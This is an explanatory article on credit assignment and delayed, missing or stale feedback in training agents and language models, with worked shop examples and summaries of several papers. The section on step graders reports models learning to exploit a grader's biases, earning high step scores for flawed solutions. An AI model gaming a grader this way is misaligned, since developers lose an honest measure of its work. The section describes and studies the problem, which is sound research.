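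RUDDER learned faster than every method the researchers compared it with on three artificial tasks, and its advantage grew with the delay. In one task, the agent received a reward at the end for defusing a bomb, but small immediate rewards for running away. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods, however. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 and the baseline on 23, a split that could easily be due to chance. RUDDER did considerably better on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. The researchers also acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can create spurious rewards.

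Later methods simplified the idea. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), some directly fitted step rewards that add up to the total score, and one fitted them using random subsets of steps to save computation. Another gave every step an equal share of the score, so separating good steps from bad ones depends on averaging over many runs. The problem has since returned in training language models by reinforcement learning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of about two years of work, describes credit assignment as the main bottleneck in this training and argues that it is qualitatively harder for agents than for models that reason about a single question.

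### How far back an outcome can reach

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) argues that the difficulty can lie in the data as well as the learning method, because an outcome may contain almost no information about an early step.

Suppose the shop is either on track or off track, and makes a profit if it is on track at the end. If it counts goods in transit, it is left on track 60% of the time, compared with 40% if it doesn't. At every later step, events have a 2.6% chance of moving it to the other condition. The table shows how many outcomes a developer would need to detect the benefit of counting goods in transit, calculated with the earlier formula.

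| Steps from the choice to the outcome | Difference in success rate | Runs needed per option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 94 |
| 10 | 12 points | 280 |
| 50 | 1.4 points | 19,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 points | 3.7 million |

Emadi proves a general version. Let Δ² measure how much the agent's situation differs after a good and a bad version of step t, and let η be the largest fraction of that difference that can survive one more step. On a task with H steps, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² of the difference remains in the outcome. When this is small, a test that uses only outcomes needs at least

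n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

runs, where ε is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss. In the shop example, η is about 0.9. Solving for distance gives the critical horizon, roughly the farthest step that n outcomes can be used to judge:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million runs are enough to trace a final outcome to decisions up to about 110 steps earlier, and doubling the number of runs extends this by fewer than seven steps. With η = 0.7 and the same Δ², the limit for a million runs is only 32 steps.

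The proof assumes that a description of the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, that the outcome depends only on the final situation, and that every step blurs the effects of earlier ones. The last assumption fits a badly sized order, which later sales gradually make irrelevant, but not the deletion of a shop's only backup, because the damage may still be clear in the outcome. Emadi tested the predicted decay only on simulated chains that met the assumptions and left estimating η from real data to future work, so these horizons are illustrative and were not measured on language-model agents.

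In the last row of the table, the choice affects only about one run in a thousand, so an agent that never learns the better option loses very little. But an early step that matters a great deal can also be hard to judge, because the agent usually fails later anyway. Suppose a proof depends on its first step, followed by 50 steps that the agent gets right 90% of the time each. With a correct first step, the agent succeeds 0.5% of the time, and with a wrong one it never does. If its accuracy on each later step rises to 99%, a correct first step leads to success 61% of the time. The first step's importance is therefore clear from outcomes only after the agent has improved at the later steps.

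Repeated attempts at the same task help less when their results are correlated. For W attempts with correlation ρ, Emadi gives the equivalent number of independent attempts as W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.2, eight attempts are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and 500 are equivalent to about five. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the correlation was about 0.49, so any number of attempts is equivalent to at most about two independent ones. This cap applies when a developer wants to judge a habit across many tasks. When a developer wants to estimate the success rate from one fixed starting point, more independently sampled attempts from that point keep improving the estimate.

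### Checks along the way

An intermediate check reduces the number of steps between a decision and the feedback on it. In the 100-step shop example, nine evenly spaced checks of whether the shop is on track would leave no step more than ten steps from the next check or the final outcome. The number of runs needed to judge the hardest step would fall from 3.7 million to about 280 per option. Emadi shows that even spacing is best in the worst case if every step blurs information equally. Otherwise, developers should place checks closer together where the blurring is strongest. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the task's length to keep the number of runs from growing exponentially.

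Even perfect checks of each step can mislead training if developers reward the total number of correct steps. On a 100-step task that allows no errors, an agent that gets 99 steps right in every run always fails. An agent that gets all 100 right in half its runs and 90 right in the others succeeds half the time, but its average total is lower, at 95. In a small test on GSM8K, Emadi found that 8 of 50 solutions had at least 80% of their steps right but still reached the wrong answer. Training on the chance that every step is correct avoids this problem, but gives a very weak learning signal while the agent still makes many mistakes. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the total and gradually shifting to the stricter goal.

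Emadi argues that these results are consistent with the theorem by Jia and colleagues that outcomes are almost as informative as step rewards. The theorem requires a coverage condition that, in Emadi's account, does not hold on long tasks where each step may fail.

In the shop example, however, coverage isn't a problem, since the shop is often in each of its two conditions. The two results are compatible there because Emadi's bound applies to learning from final outcomes alone, while the learner that Jia and colleagues studied also uses the situations in between. If a developer can see whether the shop is on track, about 94 runs per option are enough to show that counting goods in transit helps to get it on track. Other parts of the same runs show that a shop on track tends to stay on track. Together, these findings show that the habit helps, although its direct effect on profit is almost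 undetectable. As before, this works only if the learner can recognise the same situation in different runs.

### Using the environment's replies as feedback

Huo and colleagues looked for cheap checks in the text that an environment returns after each action. In ALFWorld's household tasks, "Nothing happens" usually means that the action achieved nothing, while a reply that begins "You open" usually indicates progress. Their method, EFCA, scores each reply as +1, −1 or 0. It also assigns a penalty if the last few replies were all negative, or a smaller one if none was positive. It then multiplies the step's share of the final reward by a weight:

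weight = 1 + λ × (a × reply score + b × history score)

The researchers limit the weight to a fixed range. With the coefficients that gave the best scores when they varied each one (λ = 0.4, a = 1.5 and b = 0.8), a productive action would get a weight of 1.6 before they apply that limit. An unproductive action would get 0.4, or 0.08 if all the recent actions had been unproductive too.

This weighting reduces the credit for redundant steps in successful runs. It does much less for sound steps in failed runs, because if failure earns a reward of zero, the weighted reward is also zero.

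The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GiGPO and GraphGPO, unlike GRPO, divide credit for the final outcome among steps, partly by comparing actions taken in similar situations.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 90.9% | 94.3% | 73.8% | 78.4% |
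| GraphGPO | 92.7% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| EFCA | 95.3% | 96.0% | 75.9% | 78.9% |

Most of the improvement over GRPO on ALFWorld came from methods that only divided the outcome differently. This fits Jia and colleagues' suspicion that outcome training does poorly more because of the algorithms than because of a lack of information. EFCA added another 2.6 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one, but the 0.7-point gain is within the variation between training runs. On WebShop, EFCA succeeded less often than GraphGPO, although its purchases matched the customer's request slightly better on average.

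Huo and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from other papers instead of rerunning the methods. They report a 4.0-point gain at 7B over HGPO, the method EFCA builds on, but that figure is doubtful because their table has identical HGPO results for both model sizes. The tests of EFCA's parts are also puzzling. On ALFWorld, the smaller model scored 92.0% without reweighting. Its score fell to 91.0% with only the reply score and 91.4% with only the history score, but rose to 95.3% with both. The two signals may work only in combination, or the result may depend heavily on the settings.

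### Step graders that models learn to exploit

Where the environment gives no useful replies, developers can train a model to grade each step. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) shows that a model can learn to exploit such a grader's biases in mathematics. A 1.5B-parameter model trained to maximise the product of a grader's step scores solved 14.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 39.8% after training on final answers. The 7B-parameter model lost less than a percentage point. On a set of hard problems, the grader's scores rose during training while correctness stayed flat. One solution followed a neat sequence of numbered steps but contained a basic reasoning error. The grader used in training gave these solutions an average score of 0.51, while a second grader, not used in training, gave them 0.03.

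VeriGate uses the grader only when every attempt at a problem fails, which is when GRPO learns nothing from the outcomes. The 1.5B model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in the MATH collection before training, and on 40% after one pass of GRPO training. If some attempts succeed and others fail, VeriGate trains on the final answers alone.

When VeriGate uses the grader, it gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores, so a step gets credit for making good later work possible. It then subtracts the average of these sums for the problem and divides by their standard deviation. A trick that raises every sum by the same amount, or doubles them all, therefore has no effect on training.

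This protection is limited. A phrase that adds 0.1 to every step's score adds 0.8 to the first step's sum in an eight-step solution, but only 0.1 to the last step's. Solutions with more steps can also accumulate larger sums, which could reward padding. A trick that appears in only some attempts would still give those attempts an advantage.

Limiting when the grader is used seems to matter more. The table gives the 1.5B model's average accuracy across six maths benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

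| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers only (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, only when all attempts fail | 27.8% |

Using the grader only on problems where every attempt failed raised the average by 16.7 points for the crude product and 6.1 points for VeriGate's step credit. Under this restriction, VeriGate's more careful credit assignment averaged only about one point higher than the product.

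Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves accuracy by about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model. These figures are averages of relative gains over GRPO, so a small rise from a very low score can increase them a lot. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark of competition problems, AMC, and the larger model's gain on another, AIME, was one more correct answer out of 30. On the hard problems used to study gaming, the second grader gave better marks to VeriGate's solutions than to those of the model trained on the product, but both models averaged below 0.02 for correctness.

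The researchers tested VeriGate only on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. In a shop scored by its net assets, eight runs would almost never have exactly the same result, so VeriGate would rarely use the grader, even if every run lost money. To use VeriGate there, a developer would first have to decide how much profit counts as success.

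## What happens when outcomes are missing or arrive unevenly

An agent running a business often has to make its next decision before it has all the results of earlier ones, so it learns from whichever results have arrived. If failures arrive sooner than successes, its earlier decisions look worse than they were.

### When bad news arrives first

Suppose the shop agent starts offering nearby offices a monthly snack contract, and half the offers eventually succeed. Offices that refuse do so after one day on average. Offices that accept take ten days on average, because someone has to approve the budget. If both delays follow an exponential curve, the share of replies that have arrived after t days is:

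acceptances: 1 − exp(−t/10)

refusals: 1 − exp(−t)

If the agent sends 1,000 offers on the same day, then by day 5 it has received about 197 of the 500 acceptances and 497 of the 500 refusals. The success rate among the replies is 28%. If the agent counts every unanswered offer as a failure, the rate drops to 20%.

| Days since the offers | Success rate among replies | Success rate if silence counts as refusal |
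|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 5% |
| 5 | 28% | 20% |
| 10 | 39% | 32% |
| 30 | 49% | 48% |

Sending more offers doesn't help, because a million offers would also show 28% on day 5. This bias shrinks only as the offers get older. An agent that sent offers every day and judged itself on those from the past five days would keep seeing a success rate of about 21%.

The bias can also be positive. The agent sees a sale at once but may not see the refund request for weeks, so a new product tends to look better than it is.

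Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that the better of two options can look worse if delays bias their known results in opposite directions. Suppose contract offers succeed 60% of the time, with the delays above. Free trials succeed 40% of the time, but on average satisfied customers pay after one day and the others cancel after ten. On day 5, the success rate among known results is 37% for contracts and 63% for trials.

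### Waiting, modelling and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to wait until nearly every reply is in. After 30 days the snack contracts show a success rate of 49%, but by then the agent has made a month of other decisions without this information. Advertisers face the same problem when they predict conversions, such as purchases that follow a click on an advert. According to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), 58.7% of the conversions in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day, and the rest came over a long period. A model that waits 30 days for complete results is badly out of date, but a shorter wait leaves some of the bias.

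A second remedy is to model the delay. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, did this for conversions that can come up to a month after a person sees the advert. Nobody tells the advertiser that a person has decided not to buy, so a missing conversion may be late or may never come. *Display advertising* (2017) describes Chapelle's method as a mixture model. In its simplest form, if p is the chance of a conversion and m is the average delay in days, then

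chance of no conversion report after t days = (1 − p) + p × exp(−t/m)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy later. The method finds the values that make the observed purchases, delays and lack of purchases so far most probable. If p is 50% and m is 10 days, a person who hasn't bought after 5 days still has a 38% chance of buying. After 30 days, the chance is 5%.

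For the snack contracts, by contrast, nearly every refusal arrives within five days, so about 99% of the offers still unanswered on day 5 will be accepted. An agent that knew this could count those offers as accepted and get almost exactly the right answer.

However, the agent has to know the delays. If it averages the delays of the acceptances it has received by day 5, it gets 2.3 days instead of ten, because only the quick ones have arrived. It would then estimate that 89% of acceptances had arrived and that the success rate was 22%. Chapelle's method avoids this mistake by including the cases with no reply yet, but early data may fit a high success rate with long delays about as well as a low one with short delays. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu and Vernade, 2020) gives the extreme case, in which an option always succeeds but its reports never arrive, so no amount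 of data can distinguish it from one that always fails.

A third remedy weights each result by the inverse of its chance of having arrived. On day 5, an acceptance has a 39% chance of having arrived, so each one counts 2.54 times. A refusal has a 99.3% chance and counts 1.01 times. After weighting, the 197 acceptances count as about 500 and so do the 497 refusals, which gives the correct rate of 50%. This remedy also works only if the assumed delays are right, and its estimate is noisier when few results are in. With 100 offers, the typical error is about 5 percentage points once every reply has arrived, 7 points on day 5, and 12 points on day 1, when only about five of the fifty acceptances have arrived.

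Lancewicki and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the agent to know the delays. The agent first counts every missing result as a failure, then counts every one as a success. On day 5, this puts the success rate between 24% and 60% for contracts and between 40% and 76% for trials. Because the ranges overlap, the agent keeps trying both. It avoids dropping the better option too soon, but it has to keep using the worse one until most results are in.

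### How much delay adds to regret

Theorists study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a result only for the one it picked. They measure its performance by regret:

regret = expected reward from always choosing the best option − expected reward of the learner's choices

If contracts succeed 60% of the time and trials 40%, an agent that offers 100 trials has a regret of 20 successes.

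Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that when each option's success rate is fixed, delay only adds to regret:

regret with delay ≤ bound on regret without delay + sum of Δ × G over all options

Δ is how much worse an option is than the best one, and G is the expected maximum number of that option's results that the learner is waiting for at once. The learner may choose a bad option about G extra times before it receives the results showing that the option is worse. If Δ is 0.2 and the learner never waits for more than 50 results at once, delay adds at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 lost successes, however many choices it makes.

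If an opponent can set the rewards, delay multiplies the regret bound instead. For this case, Joulani and colleagues propose running several copies of the learner, each of which waits for the result of its last choice before choosing again. If a single learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, needing 100 copies makes the bound ten times as large. Joulani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove these increases in regret are unavoidable in bandit problems.

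The additive result also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, which is false for the snack contracts. In Lancewicki and colleagues' bound, the extra regret grows with the median delay if delay and outcome are unrelated. If they are related and the best option leads by 20 points, the extra regret grows with the time it takes for 95% of results to arrive. In the first contract example, half of the replies arrive within 1.8 days, but it takes 23 days for 95% to arrive.

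In one simulation, a learner made 60,000 choices among three options. Successes of the best option and failures of the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. A standard method called UCB, which picks the option with the highest plausible success rate, favoured the worse options early on and never made up the loss. Another standard method permanently drops options that look worse, and it dropped the best one.

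Losing results at random does much less harm. If only a quarter of results ever arrive, regardless of the outcome, the bound on regret is about four times as large. The results that do arrive are still representative, unless the agent's own decisions determine which ones it sees.

### Outcomes that a decision prevents

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this example to describe data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes people can observe.

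Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, but half of them have family in the courtroom, which the judge notices and nobody writes down. If released, 10% of those with family present would miss their court date, compared with 40% of the others. The judge releases 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Of the 550 people released, 85 (15%) miss their court date. An algorithm trained on these cases would predict a 15% chance of missing court for everyone with such a record, although 25% would miss their date if the judge released them all. Weighting cases by the chance of release estimated from the records doesn't help, because identical records give every case the same weight.

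Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a stricter one releases 70%. Researchers can start with the people the lenient judge released and let the algorithm pick more to detain until 70% of all the lenient judge's defendants remain free. They know the outcomes for that 70%, so they can compare them with the stricter judge's results. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar cases, and it doesn't cover people whom even the lenient judge would detain.

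*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses cases where experts agree, on the assumption that consistency suggests they are right, but experts can share a mistake. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, presents selective labels as the central difficulty in testing AI on data from the decisions it is meant to improve.

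The shop agent faces the same problem whenever it drops a product, because it stops getting sales figures for that product. Suppose a good product sells on half of all days, and the agent permanently drops anything that doesn't sell in its first three days. It will drop one good product in eight and never find out. If a bad product sells well at first, the agent will keep it and later sales will eventually reveal the mistake, so the agent corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

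### How attention creates its own evidence

The bias can also grow over time if each decision produces the records that guide the next one. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but police records show 51 incidents in area A and 49 in area B. Each day an officer goes to the area with more recorded incidents and has a 10% chance of discovering a crime there. After 1,000 days, A has about 151 records and B still has 49, so A's share has risen from 51% to 76%. After 10,000 days it is 96%. The result would be the same if B had twice as much crime as A, because the officer would never go to B.

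*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows that sending the officer to both areas doesn't necessarily solve this. The paper models the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

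If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of balls for area A eventually settles at a random value, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal. The probability of each value depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's final share is 60% on average.

If the crime rates differ at all, even if the chance of discovering a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, as in Ensign and colleagues' example, the area with more crime eventually gets all the visits. But the urn can take an extremely long time to reach that point. The table shows the typical path starting from ten balls of each colour, ignoring chance variation.

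| Total records | B's share when the rates are 10% and 11% | B's share when the rates are 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 55% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 61% | 93% |
| 20,000 | 66% | 98% |
| B's true share of crime | 52% | 67% |

Crimes that residents report themselves reduce the distortion, because they enter the records wherever the officer goes. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, B's share settles at 73%. That is much better than 100%, but still above the true 67%.

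Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding a larger share of the records from places that get more visits. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the record only if that ball has the other area's colour. Suppose 90% of 1,000 visits go to A, and each visit to either area has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second draw keeps about 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, leaving about nine of each, which correctly suggests that the rates are equal.

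Dividing each record by the chance of a visit would give the same answer without discarding any records, since 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 are both 100. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it uses the same inverse weighting that corrects for late replies. Neither method works if the officer never visits B, because there are then no records from B to keep or reweight.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most past incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, so the first should have received 56.7% of the visits. When only discovered crimes were counted, the uncorrected urn moved toward sending every visit to the first area within 1,000 simulated days. The corrected urn appeared to settle at the right share. Filtering the data for PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime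 will occur, also brought its predictions close to the right share on average, although they remained noisy.

In these simulations, officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their correction might fail as a result.

### Errors that agents store in memory

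Language-model agents can create a similar loop when they save records of their work and consult them on later tasks. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that agents tend to follow stored successful runs, which can cause errors when the new situation is slightly different. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how storing imperfect runs affected AgentDriver, a driving agent. It compared each way of adding to the agent's memory with a version that stored the correct driving path instead of the agent's own. The agents that stored their own output did worse from the start.

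Many agents also store general rules that they infer from their runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that an error in such a rule can survive even after someone deletes the rule. For example, the shop agent's false note that a drink was discontinued would lead to records with no sales of that drink, and the agent might later infer from them that nobody wants it.

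Wang and colleagues tested a design that keeps records of past runs but writes new rules for each task and discards them afterwards. They put agents through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then tested them on separate tasks. The table compares this design with a version that stored the rules and with a basic agent that had no memory.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Rules stored | Rules discarded |
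|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the rules helped in all four cases. For Llama-4-Scout, storing them removed almost all the benefit of memory. This is fairly good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but the rules needn't have been wrong, since a rule that suited one task may have been a poor fit for the next.

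The evidence that bad rules produce more bad rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules derived from runs that used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would get both the original rule and the rules derived from those runs flagged even if none of them did any harm. The researchers call the result descriptive and say it doesn't establish cause.

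In another test, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 app-based tasks with right rules, deliberately wrong rules or no rules. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks with the right rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with the wrong ones. The gap between no rules and wrong rules is about one task.

Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, the success rate of an agent that stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. But when the design that normally discards rules kept the screened ones permanently, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

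These experiments measure how errors carry forward in memory, not the bias from late or missing reports. The agents learned the result of each training task when it ended, and the researchers chose the tasks, so an agent couldn't avoid the ones it expected to fail.

The agents did see selective outcomes in one respect. For each task, the design by Wang and colleagues chooses one of four methods for using past records, such as copying successful actions or listing mistakes to avoid, and gets feedback only on that method. It favours methods it has tried less often on similar tasks, and after a warm-up period it picks one at random 10% of the time, so that early bad luck doesn't rule out a good method. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, this approach succeeded more often on ALFWorld and WebShop than choosing at random every time or always using any one of the three methods that write new guidance.

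## How much harm out-of-date information does

An agent can act badly on information that was accurate when collected but is now out of date. Developers face a related problem when they train a model on runs that an earlier version produced. In both cases, the damage depends on how old the information is and how strongly the agent or the developers react to it.

### Correcting an error that has already changed

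Suppose the shop sells 200 bottles of water a day and the agent orders 200 every morning, for delivery three days later. On day 0, a leak destroys 20 bottles. From then on, the agent adds a fraction k of any shortage it sees to its usual order, or subtracts the same fraction of any surplus. If x(t) is the stock on day t compared with the target, then:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here d is 2, because the agent bases tomorrow's delivery on the shelf count from two days ago. The table shows how many bottles the shop has above or below its target.

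| Day | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 4 | +20 | 0 | −16 |
| 6 | +40 | +15 | −12 |
| 8 | −20 | +10 | −9 |
| 10 | −80 | −5 | −7 |
| 12 | 0 | −11 | −5 |
| 14 | +140 | −4 | −4 |

With k = 1, the agent makes the mistake described earlier, ordering the missing 20 bottles three times. The surplus then makes it cut its orders for too long, and each swing is bigger than the last. With k = 0.5, the stock still overshoots, but the swings shrink. With k = 0.1, the stock never overshoots but recovers slowly.

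The swings die out only if

k < 2·sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

At this limit, the stock follows a wave of constant size. If the wave moves through an angle θ each day, the daily change follows a wave 2·sin(θ/2) times as large, so k must equal 2·sin(θ/2). The daily change must also run opposite to the stock level from d days earlier, and the smallest angle that allows this is θ = π/(2d + 1). In this example, a stricter limit on k, dᵈ/(d + 1)^(d+1), prevents any overshoot.

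| Delay d | Swings die out if k is below | No overshoot if k is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

For long delays the first limit is close to π/(2d + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the strongest safe correction. A real agent doesn't apply a fixed k, but if it looks only at the shelf, it faces the same choice between reacting slowly and overshooting.

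### Adding pending actions to the state

The agent can avoid this choice by counting goods in transit as stock. It could then correct the whole shortage at once, and the gap would close on day 3 with no surplus.

The general form of this remedy is called state augmentation. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, describe it for an agent that sees the state of the world Δ steps late. The agent bases its decision on the last state it saw and everything it has done since:

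( s(t−Δ), u(t−Δ), …, u(t−1) )

This combination contains all the available information about the present, so standard reinforcement learning methods work on it without changes. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the delay. If a shelf can hold 100 different amounts and the agent can choose among 10 order sizes, there are 100,000 combinations at a delay of three steps and a trillion at a delay of ten. An agent that has to learn what to do in each one needs far more experience as the delay grows.

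Lee and colleagues reduce the number by merging combinations that imply the same present state. Suppose orders arrive at once but the agent sees the shelf count two days late. If it last saw 30 bottles and then added 10 and 0, or last saw 20 and then added 10 and 10, the count plus the orders comes to 40 either way. When every action has a predictable result, merging such cases loses nothing and leaves the shop with at most 100 cases, however long the delay. When chance plays a part, the method merges cases that imply similar probabilities for the present state, and Lee and colleagues give a bound on how much reward this can lose. On simulated robots, their method outperformed strong alternatives based on augmentation, especially at long delays. The theory assumes a constant delay, but a shop's delivery times may vary.

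A language-model agent's transcript usually includes its pending actions, so the agent needs no special method to record them, but this record may not be enough. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, the agents that tried to restock too early had the expected delivery date in their transcripts but treated it as evidence that the goods had arrived. An agent would be less likely to make this mistake if it labeled its goods as ordered, due or received, and marked them as received only after checking the inventory.

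### Why developers train on old runs

Training has its own delay, because a model has to finish a run before the developer can score it. In synchronous training, the developer waits for a whole batch of runs to finish before updating the model, so the slowest run delays both the update and the next batch. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in a model being trained on mathematics. By step 100, the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average had 3,536, so a system that waited for the longest answer would waste about 88% of its generation capacity.

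Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the model while other runs are still in progress. As a result, some of the training data comes from older versions of the model. Policy lag is the number of updates the policy has received since the version that produced the data. DORA, a training system that Hu and colleagues built at the Chinese company Meituan, lets each run finish under the version that started it and limits how many versions can be active at once. On 128 GPUs, it processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training.

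Not all lag brings a gain in speed. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide it into two parts:

lag = updates during generation + updates while the finished run waits

If the system generates runs faster than the trainer can use them, finished runs pile up in a queue. The trainer is already working at full speed, so the queue only makes its data older.

### What importance weights and clipping correct

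Old runs contain the old policy's choices in the old proportions. Suppose the old shop agent ordered 8 boxes of crisps half the time and 10 boxes the other half, while the new one orders 8 boxes 80% of the time. A developer can correct for this by weighting each choice by

r = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

An old order for 8 boxes then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and an old order for 10 boxes counts 0.4 times.

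For a whole run, the weight is the product of the ratios at every token, and it can become enormous even when each ratio is close to 1. GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task, therefore weights each token separately and clips the result. If A is the token's advantage, its contribution is

the smaller of r·A and clip(r)·A

where clip(r) typically keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. In a successful run, the token stops affecting the update once the new policy is more than 20% likelier than the old one to produce it. In a failed run, it stops once the new policy is more than 20% less likely to.

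Clipping restrains further change in a direction the policy has already moved, but it doesn't remove the mismatch between the old and new policies. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that whole-run weights without clipping would remove the bias from the main part of the update, provided the advantages didn't depend on the old policy. Token weights don't correct for how often the new policy would have reached each point in the text. GRPO's advantages also depend on the old policy, because they compare each run with the average of its group.

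### The evidence that a small lag is harmless

Hu and colleagues argue that a small lag does almost no harm. In their training logs, current runs succeeded 58.9% of the time and runs one version old succeeded 55.6% of the time. They attribute the gap to difficulty, because hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to finish after an update. The median answer had 1,015 tokens if it was current and 1,495 if it was one version old. The delay is therefore related to the result, as it was with the slow replies to the snack contracts.

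When the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, the gap almost disappeared:

| Share of attempts that succeeded on the problem | Current runs | One version old |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| 25–50% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 50–75% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Over 75% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured difficulty by the success rate. If an older policy solved a problem 40% of the time instead of 60%, the problem would move to a harder group, and the averages within both groups might barely change. The table also shows only how well an older policy performs, while the concern about lag is how learning from that policy's runs affects a newer one.

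Hu and colleagues have more direct evidence from training. Over 100 steps, the average reward closely followed that of synchronous training with DORA's lag limit set to either one or three versions, although learning was moderately slower with three. Li and colleagues found a similar slowdown with Qwen3-8B, which improved more slowly early in training as they allowed more lag. The effect was clearest when they allowed a lag of eight.

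Discarding the oldest runs is a poor solution because it removes a disproportionate share of hard problems. It would also remove many of the problems most useful for GRPO training, which are those the model solves about half the time. Li and colleagues instead discard runs only when the queue is too long, and they use a score to choose which ones. The score counts time in the queue in full, but gives less weight to lag from generation if the current policy would still assign the run's text a similar probability. With the same time budget, this method raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 18.7% over asynchronous training without a filter, and it matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU time.

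### When training collapses

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, found much worse effects when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with plain GRPO and data of different ages. With current data, training was stable. With a lag of 8 updates, the model improved until around update 220, when its reward and accuracy dropped abruptly and didn't recover. With a lag of 16 the collapse came around update 150, and with a lag of 32 around update 130.

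They noticed that consecutive updates pushed the model in unrelated directions when the data were current, but in similar directions before a collapse. At a lag of 16, the similarity began to rise around update 80, well before the drop in reward. Their remedy, Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), shrinks the part of each update that repeats the previous one, and skips the new update if the two are too similar. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

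| Model | Current data | Lag of 16, plain GRPO | Lag of 16, GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
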